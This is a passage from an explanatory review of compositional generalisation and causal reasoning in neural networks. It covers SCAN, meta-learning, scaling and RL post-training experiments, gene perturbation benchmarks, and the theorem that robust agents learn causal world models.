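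A factorised form is a more flexible restriction. Bravo-Hermsdorff, Watson and colleagues (2023), in *Intervention Generalization*, give an example with three switches, which might stand for three genes that a laboratory can knock out. They assume that the probability of each result x is proportional to

f₁(x; switches 1 and 2) × f₂(x; switches 2 and 3).

Switches 1 and 3 never appear in the same factor. The laboratory has tried six of the eight settings, but never one with both of those switches on. The result with all three switches on is still identifiable. Writing 1 for on and 0 for off,

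P(x; 1,1,1) ∝ P(x; 1,1,0) × P(x; 0,1,1) / P(x; 0,1,0).

Dividing the first setting by the last isolates the effect of turning on switch 1 while switch 2 is on. Multiplying the result by the remaining setting applies that effect to a case where switch 3 is already on. Switches 1 and 2 share a factor and may interact in any way, so the laboratory must have tried all four of their combinations.

Confounding can add a second problem. Saengkyongam and Silva (2020), in *Learning Joint Nonlinear Effects from Single-variable Interventions*, construct two models that make the same predictions for all observational data and all experiments on single treatments, but different predictions for joint experiments. In a simple illustration of their models, half of all people have a hidden trait. Those people choose both treatments for themselves, and the rest choose neither. When an experimenter gives everyone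 the second treatment, only people with the trait recover. The others may have failed to recover because they lacked the trait or because they had not taken the first treatment. Giving everyone the second treatment and withholding the first would distinguish the two explanations. Half of the people would recover if recovery depends on the trait, and none would if it depends on the first treatment.

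In that example, some people had already received the second treatment without the first, so the combination was not new. The data were misleading because a hidden trait had determined who went without the first treatment. Saengkyongam and Silva prove that the joint effect becomes identifiable if the noise is additive and normally distributed, even if the treatments interact. Kekić and colleagues allow other kinds of noise but require each treatment, together with its own confounder, to contribute separately to the outcome. They also require every combination of treatments in the joint experiment to be possible in the observational data. Their theorem therefore removes confounding only for combinations within the support of that data.

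### Working out the fourth group from three

Mahajan and colleagues use the same arithmetic for images. They assume that each value of each factor assigns a score, or energy, to every possible image, and that the probability of an image depends on the sum of its scores:

P(x | z) ∝ exp(−E₁(x, z₁) − E₂(x, z₂) − …).

The scores themselves can be as complicated as one likes. Under this assumption,

P(x | blue cube) ∝ P(x | red cube) × P(x | blue sphere) / P(x | red sphere),

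so three groups determine the fourth. Red cubes and blue spheres alone would not determine either of the other groups. Mahajan and colleagues prove that this kind of arithmetic reaches all the combinations that their assumption allows anyone to infer, and that nothing beyond those can be inferred.

When the assumption holds, a few combinations can be enough to cover the rest. Of the 24 pairs of eight colours and three shapes, ten would be enough, for example cubes in all eight colours plus a red sphere and a red cylinder. If combinations are drawn at random, the number needed grows only a little faster than the number of factors times the number of values per factor. For three factors with 100 values each, Mahajan and colleagues' formula gives about 15,000 of the million combinations for a 90% chance of covering them all, although they prove it only for sufficiently large numbers of values.

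Training on the right groups is not enough to get this benefit, because a network trained in the ordinary way to predict the group learns to give missing groups zero probability. Mahajan and colleagues instead build the sum of scores into the classifier, then correct its outputs for the groups that may appear in use. Liu, Li and Niu (2026), in *Shift by Analogy for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning*, apply a similar rule inside a model that links images to text. They take the difference an attribute makes to one object and add it to another object to estimate where images of an unseen pair should lie.

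Some models add the effects of components even when no one has checked that those effects are additive. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, studied kernel models, which predict from the similarity between a new input and the training examples. For a pair seen in training, the output can include a value for each component plus a value specific to the pair. An unseen pair has no pair-specific value, so the output is just the sum of the two component values. Such a model could not learn from separate trials of two treatments that they cancel each other.

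### New objects and new instructions

A new arrangement of objects can change even the number of causes. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (Ejaz and Bareinboim, 2026) gives an example from simulated traffic. In the true model, a driver brakes if any signal that controls the car shows "walk" to pedestrians, or if a pedestrian is crossing in front of the car, but 20% of the time the driver is inattentive and does the opposite. In a rival model, the driver responds to the signals only when an odd number of them show "walk". The two models are identical in every scene where a car has at most one signal. In a new scene with two signals, both showing "walk" and nobody crossing, the probability of braking is 0.8 in the true model and 0.2 in the rival.

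Signals and pedestrians cause braking in both models, so knowing what affects what would not show which model is right. Ejaz and Bareinboim prove more generally that every true model has a rival that matches it in all the observed scenes but differs in the new one. The two models differ in what someone would observe there without intervening. Ejaz and Bareinboim also give conditions, stated as graphs of objects and their relations, under which results do carry over to new scenes.

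The SCAN benchmark provides an even clearer case of failure without confounding. A network translates commands into actions, so "run twice" becomes RUN RUN. In one version, the training set contains "jump" on its own and every command without "jump", and the test set contains the remaining commands, such as "jump twice". A fixed rule produces the actions from the command, and no hidden variable affects both, so the probability of an action sequence is the same whether someone observes the command or sets it.

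A network can still fail, because the training set does not determine the answer to "jump twice". A function that translates every training command correctly but outputs a single JUMP for that command has no training error. Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, describes recombining components as an intervention on the input distribution, but also classes it as a form of covariate shift. The rule from commands to actions stays the same, while the new commands lie outside the support of the training distribution.

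### Constituent structure

Long before this causal reading, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn offered another explanation in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They observed that people who can think one thought can also think certain related ones. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They explained this by constituent structure. In their account, the representation of a thought contains representations of John, Mary and loving as parts, and mental processes respond to how those parts are arranged. Someone who has the parts and the processes can then form both thoughts.

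Their target was connectionism, the view that networks of simple units can explain thinking. They argued that a network that merely associates patterns of activity could be built to represent one of these thoughts but not the other. A network could avoid this by implementing a system of symbols with parts, but then the explanation would lie in the symbols rather than the network. On this view, a network fails on "jump twice" because it does not represent "jump" as a part that can replace "run", and removing correlations from the data would not necessarily help.

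The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky replied with a way to represent structure in patterns of activity. Each word has a vector (a list of numbers), and so does each role, such as "lover" or "loved". Multiplying every number in John's vector by every number in the vector for "lover" binds the two together. Doing the same for Mary and "loved", then adding the results, gives a single pattern for "John loves Mary". Swapping the roles gives a different pattern, and further multiplication can recover who has which role. This shows that a network can represent structure without storing separate symbols, but not that ordinary training will produce such patterns.

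Training may still favour structure somewhat. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, found that networks learn simpler, more structured mappings faster than less structured ones. If so, some of the structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought had to come from the architecture could come from learning. But faster learning does not ensure that a network ends up with the structured solution, especially if a shortcut is simpler.

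### What must be known in advance

Li gives a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for a network to be guaranteed to succeed on new combinations. The simplest example has three inputs, each 0 or 1, and the output y is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Training covers six of the eight cases:

| x₁ and x₃ | y if x₂ = 0 | y if x₂ = 1 | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
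| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

In training, y equals x₂ except when x₁ is 0 and x₃ is 1. A network that learned this rule would be wrong in both missing cases. In all 25 runs of Li's experiment, an ordinary network got every training case right and both missing cases wrong.

Li's alternative network first computes an intermediate value h from x₁ and x₂, and then computes the answer from h and x₃. Its guarantee has three requirements:

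1. The steps of the network match the steps of the task. Here the task first works out whether x₁ and x₂ differ, and then whether that result differs from x₃.
2. The value of h is unambiguous, so training cases that need different intermediate results have different values of h.
3. The value of h carries nothing superfluous. Since there are only two intermediate results, h takes only two values.

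The missing case 1, 0, 0 shows why this works. Its first two inputs differ, as they do in the training case 0, 1, 0, so h must be the same in both cases. The third input is also the same, so the network correctly gives the same answer, 1. With all three requirements in place, the network got both missing cases right in every run. When Li removed any one requirement, it got both wrong in every run.

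Meeting the second requirement depends on the training data. Without the two cases in which x₁ is 0 and x₃ is 1, y would equal x₂ throughout training, and h could copy x₂. Adding noise to h and penalising large values can help meet the third requirement by removing information the answer does not need. The first has to come from knowledge of the task, which Li regards as unavoidable.

Knowing which inputs affect the output would not be enough. The same y can be computed by comparing x₁ with x₃ first and bringing in x₂ afterwards. That procedure is correct in all eight cases, but a network built to match it would not be guaranteed to generalize, because its first step would receive x₁ = 1 with x₃ = 0, a combination that never occurred in training.

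In this theorem, "necessary" means only necessary for guaranteed success. Li assumes that success can be guaranteed only if each component has already received every input it will get in the test, or if some equivalent constraint holds. A network that doesn't meet the condition may still give the right answers.

Kong and colleagues arrive at a similar requirement for images. Someone who has never seen a peacock eating rice can imagine it after seeing a chicken eat rice, because both birds have beaks. The beak and the rice may interact in any way, as long as the training images cover that interaction. A new combination works if each mechanism receives only inputs within the range covered for it in training, though different training images can cover different mechanisms. This condition is easier to meet when mechanisms have fewer inputs.

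They also show that the structure does not always have to be supplied by hand. Under certain conditions, pairs of images and captions are enough to recover the hidden concepts and the connections between them. One condition is that the image preserves all the information in those concepts. This approach requires general assumptions about how images arise, but not advance knowledge of the particular structure of peacocks and chickens.

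### How far the premise holds

Premise 3 describes features such as colour and shape well, and it explains why a network that relied on their correlation fails when someone breaks it. To explain success as well, it must add that each factor's contribution stays the same, or changes in a known way, when the other factors change. Premise 2 similarly needed the claim that most mechanisms stay the same. White wine and interacting drugs do not satisfy the simplest version of the condition added to premise 3.

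Treating novel combinations as interventions adds less when the combinations are commands. Calling "jump twice" an intervention on the input does not distinguish it from any other change in which commands people give. For new arrangements of objects, this approach needs a causal model whose equations can take a varying number of inputs. Even then, the equations for one signal may not determine what happens with two.

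Defenders of the causal argument can reply that the missing restrictions are also causal. Mahajan and colleagues relate their separate energies to the principle of independent mechanisms, and Kong and colleagues derive their account from causal modularity. This reply is persuasive for photographs, where light, paint and vegetables are separate parts of the process. It is less persuasive for Li's three inputs, because comparing x₁ with x₂ first gives the same result as comparing x₁ with x₃ first under every intervention on the inputs, yet only one of the two orders comes with a guarantee.

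Adding red spheres to a training set of red cubes and blue spheres removes the perfect correlation between colour and shape, so a network can no longer rely on colour alone. Whether it then recognises a blue cube depends on how it combines colour and shape.

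## How well networks generalise to new combinations

A network can get a new combination wrong for at least three reasons. It may have relied on a correlation between the elements that the new combination breaks, the failure the causal argument predicts. The training set may include too few combinations for the network to learn how the elements combine. Or the network may fail to recognise one of the elements, as when it mistakes cubes for spheres whatever their colour. These reasons can overlap. A training set of red cubes and blue spheres, for example, has both a perfect correlation between colour and shape and too few combinations. But experimenters can often separate the reasons by varying the combinations while keeping the number of examples fixed, or by testing each element in combinations the network saw in training.

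### A verb that appeared only on its own

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, the test that includes "jump twice". Its 20,910 commands use 13 words, and each has exactly one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. They trained 180 designs of recurrent network, a type that reads a command one word at a time, and divided the commands into training and test sets in several ways. The best design for each division scored as follows:

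| Training set | Test set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% of commands | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Commands that need up to 22 actions | Commands that need 24 to 48 | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" on its own, and every command without it | Longer commands with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "Jump" on its own, and every command without it | Longer commands with "jump" | 1.2% |

New combinations were not difficult in general. Even a random 4% of the commands was enough for about 93% accuracy on the rest.

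In training, "turn left" and "jump" each appeared only as a command on its own, yet the networks mostly succeeded with new combinations of "turn left" and failed with those of "jump". A broken correlation between a command and standing alone therefore cannot by itself explain the failure. The answers in the training set help to explain the difference. The action LTURN also occurs in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", so the training set showed how it combines with other actions, whereas JUMP occurred only in the answer to "jump". The networks translated "jump" correctly on its own, so the failure was not due to mistranslating the word itself.

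The remaining explanation is that the training set covers too few combinations. When Lake and Baroni added 8 longer commands with "jump" to the training set, accuracy on the others rose to 38.3%. It reached 77.8% with 16 added commands and 88.4% with 32. They suspected that people would need no such examples, so whether a training set covers enough combinations depends partly on the learner.

### Practice in learning new words

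Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tested how well people interpret new combinations of words and then tried to give a network the same ability. They showed 25 people 14 examples from an invented language and asked them to interpret 10 new phrases. In one version, "dax" stood for a red circle and "fep" tripled whatever came before it, so "dax fep" meant three red circles. People gave the exact answer 80.7% of the time.

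The network was a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, with only 1.4 million weights. It was trained on 100,000 short exercises, each with its own randomly generated grammar. A word that named a colour in one exercise could name a different colour, or an operation such as tripling, in the next. Memorising word meanings was therefore useless, and the network had to learn to work them out from a few examples in each exercise so that it could interpret new phrases.

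The network gave the exact answer 82.4% of the time on the language that people had learned, which was not among its training exercises. This score is close to people's partly because Lake and Baroni had also trained the network to make human-like mistakes about as often as people did. The best of ten trained networks made no mistakes when it always gave its most probable answer.

A similar method, in which words changed their meanings during training, almost solved the "jump" problem in SCAN. The error rate was 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for the same kind of network with ordinary training. The network still got every one of SCAN's longer action sequences wrong. Lake and Baroni conclude that this training works when a new exercise resembles the practice exercises, even if its phrases are new.

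The exercises resemble the many environments that invariant prediction needs, because word meanings change from one exercise to the next and only the method of working them out stays useful. But the network started without a causal graph or rules of grammar, so more suitable training data was enough to produce this kind of composition.

*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that large language models can also combine new concepts from examples in a prompt. One suggestion it discusses is that they get some of the same practice from ordinary text, because some passages reward a model for learning to do this. According to the paper, the reason for the ability is less clear than in the experiments with invented grammars.

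### Larger networks and more varied combinations

In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) asked whether network size and data alone are enough for generalising to new combinations. They built tasks out of modules, each a table of numbers. A task might take a weighted sum of 3 of 16 modules, and that sum determined how inputs turned into outputs. A plain network received an input and a description of the task and had to produce the output. They kept many of the tasks out of training and tested the network on those.

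With enough training tasks, larger networks consistently did better on new tasks. In the version with 16 modules, they accounted for at least 95% of the variation in the correct outputs, whether the task description was a sentence, a code or a few worked examples. The number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

A larger network can also memorise more, so it isn't obvious that size should help. Redhardt and colleagues point out that to memorise every task, a network must grow exponentially with the number of modules in a task. They prove that a network can instead compute the combinations with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of modules available. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a network.

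Success also depended on which combinations the training set contained. Networks failed on tasks that mixed two halves of the modules if the training data never combined modules from different halves. Redhardt and colleagues prove that different sets of modules can then produce identical training data, so no learner could be sure of the right answer. The smallest example is a training set of only red cubes and blue spheres, where adding red spheres connects the two halves. Scores also fell when some modules were rare, but not when a few were very common.

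*COGITAO* (2025) reports that, in a test on visual puzzles, increasing network size from 1 million to 25 million weights did not significantly improve performance on new combinations. But each network had the same 100,000 training examples, so this result doesn't contradict a finding about larger networks with sufficient data.

Collections of real images cover combinations poorly. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) note in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* that even a set of 400 million captioned images has few or no examples of a "tiny seat" or a "melted apple". They trained a standard image network to name two properties of an image, such as a digit and its colour, and controlled which pairs of values appeared in its training data.

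Their best-known result is that quadrupling the number of images hardly helped, and accuracy on new pairs remained 60% to 80% lower than on familiar ones. This is weak evidence against scale, because each property in that experiment had three values and each value occurred in only one pair. Every digit always had the same colour, so no number of extra images could have separated the two properties.

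In a second experiment, each value occurred in two pairs, so training covered six of the nine. If the scores are separate, as Mahajan and colleagues assume, these six are enough to work out the other three. Yet accuracy at recognising digits fell by about 78% on the new pairs. In another image collection, accuracy at recognising a shape's orientation fell by only 3%. The networks recognised both properties almost perfectly in familiar pairs, so the difficulty was in separating them.

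Accuracy improved when Uselis and colleagues kept the number of images fixed and added more pairs or more values. The networks went through roughly three stages:

| Share of pairs in training | What the network learned | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Mostly shortcuts | About chance |
| 25% to 75% | Features that reveal each property, but not in a consistent form | 60% to 80% |
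| Over 75% | A nearly additive code | Above 90% on most image collections |

In an additive code, the network's internal vector for a red cube is the sum of a vector for red and a vector for cube. Uselis and colleagues prove that if a network already has such a code, training on two pairs containing each value, such as red or cube, is enough for it to learn to recognise all the other pairs. But their networks developed an additive code only after training on most of the pairs.

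Large pretrained models had part of this structure. CLIP, which learned from images with captions, was best at colours, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone, was best at shapes. On every image collection, the best model recognised at least one property in new pairs more than 90% of the time, but no model did so for all properties.

Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, trained more than 5,000 image models and varied how unfamiliar the test images were. In an easier version, a model tested on a small blue cube has seen small blue spheres, small red cubes and large blue cubes in training, so every pair of the cube's properties is familiar. In the hardest version, some test images share only one property with even the closest training image. On two of the six image collections, most models were almost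 perfect on easier versions but struggled on the hardest. Nearly all the models were perfect on familiar combinations, so weak perception is unlikely to explain the difficulty.

They then changed the network and kept the images the same. One design used a separate network for each property. A cheaper design separated only the first layer, so that mistakes about colour, for instance, could not alter the part of that layer used for shape. The table gives the share of images in new combinations for which each design named every property correctly:

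| Image collection | Standard network | Separate first layer | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-RAVEN | 11% | 66% | 76% |
| CLEVR | 25% | 54% | 54% |
| MPI3D | 42% | 54% | 71% |
| Cars3D | 34% | 44% | 47% |

The separate networks needed 300% to 600% more weights, while the separate first layers needed at most 16% more. Since the training images were the same, these gains came from the networks' structure rather than from broader coverage in the training data. But this structure requires someone to list the relevant properties in advance and label them in every training image.

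Symbolic tasks differ greatly in how much coverage they need. In *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025), each task was to decide whether certain positions in a string of 15 digits held an odd number of ones. After training on about 122 tasks, a transformer that wrote out its intermediate steps solved about 6,400 new ones with over 95% accuracy. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (2025) studied chains of lookups, in which each result determines the next lookup. Doubling the number of symbols multiplied the data needed by four to six, and the increase was about as steep for a network with 1.5 billion weights as for one with 68 million.

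### Rewarding answers and imitating them

Developers now train language models in several stages, and the later stages affect how well a model combines what it learned earlier. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, separated the stages in a controlled experiment. They first taught 25 functions to a language model with 8 billion weights. Each function alters a string of letters and has a meaningless name such as "func_16". They then trained copies of the model in different ways and tested each copy on combinations of functions that had not appeared in this second stage.

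In one method, imitation, the researchers trained the model to reproduce its own correct solutions to the problems. In the other, reinforcement learning, the model received a reward whenever its final answer was right.

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Under 25% | Near zero |
| Imitation on pairs of functions | 15% | At most 2.6% |
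| Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions | 64% | 27% |

The model succeeded because it practised on combinations with a training method that made good use of that practice. Reinforcement learning on single functions also failed, although the model acted just as freely. The functions have no hidden common causes, so observing correct solutions could in principle have been enough. The result therefore does not clearly support Pearl's ladder, even though reinforcement learning is on the rung of intervention.

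Other experiments also suggest that practice on combined problems helps. *OMEGA* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on each above 69%, but the models then almost always failed on problems that needed two skills together. Yuan and colleagues attribute that failure to training that included no combined problems. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on two-part problems raised accuracy on three-part ones from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion weights, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but training on the individual skills did not reliably help with the combined tasks.

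Researchers disagree about whether any of this is new ability. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught versions of a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, backwards or both, then trained them on harder puzzles with reinforcement learning. The model that knew both strategies learned when to use each and reached at least 95%. The models that knew only one levelled off at 50% to 60%, and no new strategy appeared.

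Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found more favourable results on symbol-rewriting puzzles. Reinforcement learning combined basic steps into longer valid moves, and the model then solved problems that it had rarely solved before reinforcement learning, even when given many more attempts. Training by imitation instead produced many invalid shortcuts. These findings are compatible with the earlier, less favourable result if reinforcement learning can combine steps the model already knows into procedures but seldom invents a step it lacks.

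Some failures in these tests have little to do with combining functions. After reinforcement learning, 55% of the remaining errors in Yuan and colleagues' experiment were mistakes about a single function. *Debugging code world models* (2026) used the same string functions to test models that predict what a program will do. It kept only functions that the models handled well individually, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. The models still got much worse as chains of these functions grew longer, but they reliably handled chains of functions on other types of data. The paper traces the problem to the way the models represent strings, which is closer to weak perception than to an inability to combine functions.

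### Two genes at once

Experiments on cells can test generalisation to combinations of actual interventions. Biologists can raise or lower the activity of a gene and measure how the activity of the other genes changes. They can't try every pair, because about 20,000 human genes make about 200 million pairs. As with the two treatments, experiments on two genes separately do not determine the effect of changing both.

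Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep-learning models with deliberately simple methods. Five of the seven were foundation models, large networks first trained on general data about cells. To predict the effect of changing two genes at once, one simple method added the effects of changing each gene alone. None of the seven models did better than the simple methods.

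Adding the effects of the two single genes assumes that the genes never interact. To predict better than this sum, a model has to predict which pairs interact and how, and none of the seven models did this well enough. The most likely reason is that the data covered too few pairs. Experiments on the single genes were available, so the shortfall didn't come from having to infer the effects of interventions from associations.

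Other groups have found much the same. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) at Pfizer describe a simple method that beat the best deep-learning models. In *Systema*, simple averages did about as well as three leading models on ten datasets. For changes to single genes, the average was taken over all the altered cells, so the prediction was the same whichever gene the experimenters had changed. If such a prediction scores well, the score must mostly reflect what altered cells have in common.

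Earlier results may have looked better because of the methods chosen for comparison. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, which introduced one of the three models, reported that its model outperformed the alternatives. For single genes, it compared the model with another deep-learning model, a method that predicted no change and one that spread the effect along an estimated network of genes, but not with a plain average.

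The question is still open. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* reports that foundation models show no advantage on new single or double changes in many benchmarks, but do better on other measures of accuracy in some more recent ones. It concludes that "the jury is still out". On the related task of predicting how a new group of cells will respond to a familiar stimulus, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* also favours a simple method, based on results from four datasets.

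### Frontier models in late 2026

The strongest language models now solve problems that most experts cannot, but Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, cite several studies in which models still combine familiar steps unreliably. Their remedy is to change what the model reads through its harness, the software that decides which text it receives and which tools it can use. In most harnesses, the model rereads the whole history of a task at every step, and a long history may be unlike anything in its training. In Zhang and colleagues' harness, the model instead writes short programs that split the material into pieces and pass each piece to a fresh copy of the model.

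They trained a model with 30 billion weights on short tasks, with and without this harness, then tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times longer. Without the harness, the model often scored higher in training but improved less on the long tasks. With it, scores on the long tasks rose roughly in step with training scores. The whole task was new, but each copy of the model received a familiar kind of input. This is close to the condition Li and Kong and colleagues derived, in which every component receives only inputs like those in its training. The harness therefore compensates for thin coverage by reducing how much the model needs.

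Models have also improved very quickly on some unfamiliar tasks. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover by acting. People could solve all of them, but frontier models scored under 1%. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported that by November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up. Astra scored 100% on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models.

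The March scores therefore did not mark a permanent limit on such systems. The rise is harder to interpret as evidence about composition, because the test doesn't separate the ability to combine known elements from the ability to explore or remember. Astra's two scores also show that a good part of its remaining failures depended on the set-up. Because the player can intervene in each environment, success on the test does not refute an argument about learning from a fixed body of data.

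Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, looked for remaining weaknesses with 544 questions that people find easy, built from ones that some model had answered wrongly. The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The average fell to 86% when a question counted as correct only if a model was consistently right across repeated tries and close variants.

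A fall of this size can occur even if the models don't depend on superficial details of a question. A model that was right 97% of the time and made random errors would get five versions in a row right about 86% of the time. The types of error are more informative. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with those questions than with text questions. On this exam, then, weak perception explains more of the failures than difficulty with combining does, although a model can also misread an image because it has learned a shortcut.

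## Whether robust behaviour requires a causal model

In the drug example, the network that took hypertension as an input was still right after the order to treat everyone. This seems to be an exception to premise 4, that doing well under interventions requires causal information, but the order is only one possible intervention. If a change of diet instead gave everyone hypertension, the network would predict that all treated patients survive, as those with hypertension did in the old records, but only a quarter of them would. To be right in both cases, a predictor has to use hypertension after the order to treat everyone and ignore it after the change of diet.

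Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent of any design that does well under a large enough set of interventions must have learned a causal model of its environment.

### Regret and local interventions

An agent here is anything that makes decisions to get a high payoff. A classifier counts, since its decision is a label and its payoff is higher when the label is right. The agent's regret is the gap between its average payoff and the best average payoff possible with the same information. The causal model in the theorem is a causal graph plus the probability of each variable given its direct causes. Such a model can predict the effects of interventions but can't answer counterfactual questions.

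The interventions are restricted to what Richens and Everitt call local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that depends only on the variable's own value, such as setting it to a constant, adding 3 to it or swapping yes for no. A rule such as "make Y copy X" is not local. It would create a loop if Y already caused X, so anyone using it would need to know part of the graph in advance. A mixture of local interventions, such as adding random noise to a measurement, applies one of several at random with fixed probabilities.

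There are three theorems:

1. *Optimal behaviour determines the causal model.* Given the agent's best decisions under every mixture of local interventions, one can work out the causal graph and its probabilities, for all the variables that influence the payoff.
2. *Near-optimal behaviour determines it approximately.* If regret is never more than δ, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ, as long as δ is small. The recovered graph may lack some weak arrows, but it contains no false ones.
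3. *A causal model is enough.* Someone with the exact model can work out the best decisions under any of these interventions, and for any payoff that depends on the same variables. Small errors in the model lead to small regret.

The first two theorems exclude tasks in which the same decision rule is best in every environment, since being robust there takes no knowledge. They also hold only for "almost all" environments, in the same sense as the causal hierarchy theorem. In one exception, X affects how widely Y varies but not its average, and the payoff depends only on the average. Changing X then never changes the best decision, so the agent's decisions reveal nothing about X.

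Richens and Everitt show that an agent must be able to answer nearly all questions about interventions to decide well under all these shifts. The hierarchy theorem does not imply this, because it leaves open the possibility that answering only a few would be enough.

### Recovering the model from an agent's guesses

Suppose an agent earns one point for correctly guessing Y, which is 0 or 1, and sees nothing before it guesses. We want to learn P(Y = 1) by watching the guesses. We tell the agent that with probability q nobody will intervene, and otherwise someone will force Y to 0.

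Y is now 1 with probability q × P(Y = 1). The best guess is 1 if that probability is more than one half and 0 if it is less. When q is small, the agent guesses 0, and we raise q until the guess switches to 1. If it switches at q = 0.625, then 0.625 × P(Y = 1) = 0.5, so P(Y = 1) = 0.8.

To find out whether X affects Y, we repeat the procedure, but in the cases where we previously left the world alone, we now set X:

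| What happens with probability q | The guess switches at | Chance that Y = 1 in that case |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | q = 0.625 | 0.8 |
| Someone sets X to 1 | q = 0.556 | 0.9 |
| Someone sets X to 0 | q = 0.714 | 0.7 |

Setting X to 1 makes Y more likely to be 1 than setting X to 0 does, so X affects Y. If both switches had come at the same q, X would have had no effect. If the chance that Y = 1 is below one half, the guess never switches to 1, but we can force Y to 1 instead of 0 and look for the opposite switch. The full proof repeats this argument for one variable after another.

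An imperfect agent's switching point gives only a range for each probability. If its regret can be as high as 0.1 points, it may guess either way whenever the chance that Y is 1 lies between 0.45 and 0.55. The switch at 0.556 then shows only that P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is between 0.81 and 0.99, and the switch at 0.714 that P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) is between 0.63 and 0.77. These ranges don't overlap, so X must still affect Y. With regret of up to 0.2 points, the ranges are 0.72 to 1 and 0.56 to 0.84, which overlap, so the effect could be zero. This is why the graph recovered in the second theorem leaves out weak causal relations.

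The method can also uncover relations between unobserved variables. Richens and Everitt imagine a doctor deciding whether to give pain relief to patients who may have either of two diseases. The doctor can't see the diseases but adapts well whenever a treatment has cured one of them in the whole group. By watching how the prescriptions change, an observer could learn how common each disease is and whether one causes the other.

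They tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which could affect the other, and an agent with two possible decisions. The agent picked at random whenever the worse decision was within its permitted regret. Even when that regret was 30% of the payoff difference between the two decisions before any shift, the method found the right causal structure in about 90% of the environments. The agents were simulated to satisfy the regret bound, not trained networks, and the method was given the list of variables and the payoffs. So the experiment shows that the method can work even when agents make quite large errors, but not that any existing network is robust enough for it to work.

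### What the theorem assumes

The set of shifts includes all mixtures of local interventions on all the variables, even those the agent never sees. Richens and Everitt point out that mixing interventions that fix the value of every variable can produce any joint distribution. A robust agent in this sense therefore does nearly as well as possible under every distribution its variables could have. No working system comes close. The sixteen tasks that Nastl and Hardt studied covered only a few shifts each, so their finding that non-causal features helped in new environments is compatible with the theorem. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts would still require some causal knowledge, but they do not prove how much. Their theorem also does not cover shifts that are not interventions, such as new variables or a change in how people select cases.

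The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which shift has occurred. In the guessing game, the agent saw nothing of the world but knew the value of q. The Alignment Forum post *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* objects that this amounts to giving the agent a sense organ outside the world, whereas real agents have to detect changes with senses that are part of it. Richens and Everitt argue that knowing the shift only makes the task easier, so any knowledge the agent needs here it would also need without being told. They are right, but this assumption still limits how far the theorem applies to ordinary systems. An agent that sees nothing and isn't told q has to make the same guess every time, so it can't have low regret at every q. For many tasks, no agent could be robust in the required sense without being told about the shift.

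A third assumption is that the agent's decision does not change the parts of the environment that affect its payoff. This holds for a classifier, whose labels don't alter the photographs, but not for a robot or a program that sets prices. *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in MultiAgent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025) calls the assumption strong. Richens and Everitt thought it mainly simplified their proofs, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) confirmed that the result doesn't need it. Their paper, *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proves that agents whose actions affect their environment must also have learned its causal model if they adapt to distribution shifts.

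Here, "learned" means only that someone can reconstruct the causal model from the agent's decisions. The agent need not store the model in a readable form or consult it. A huge table with the right decision for every possible shift would satisfy the theorem without containing a graph. The Alignment Forum post therefore calls the term "world model" misleading. It compares the theorem with a classical economics result, which shows that anyone whose choices obey certain rules acts as if maximising some quantity, but not that the person has that quantity in mind.

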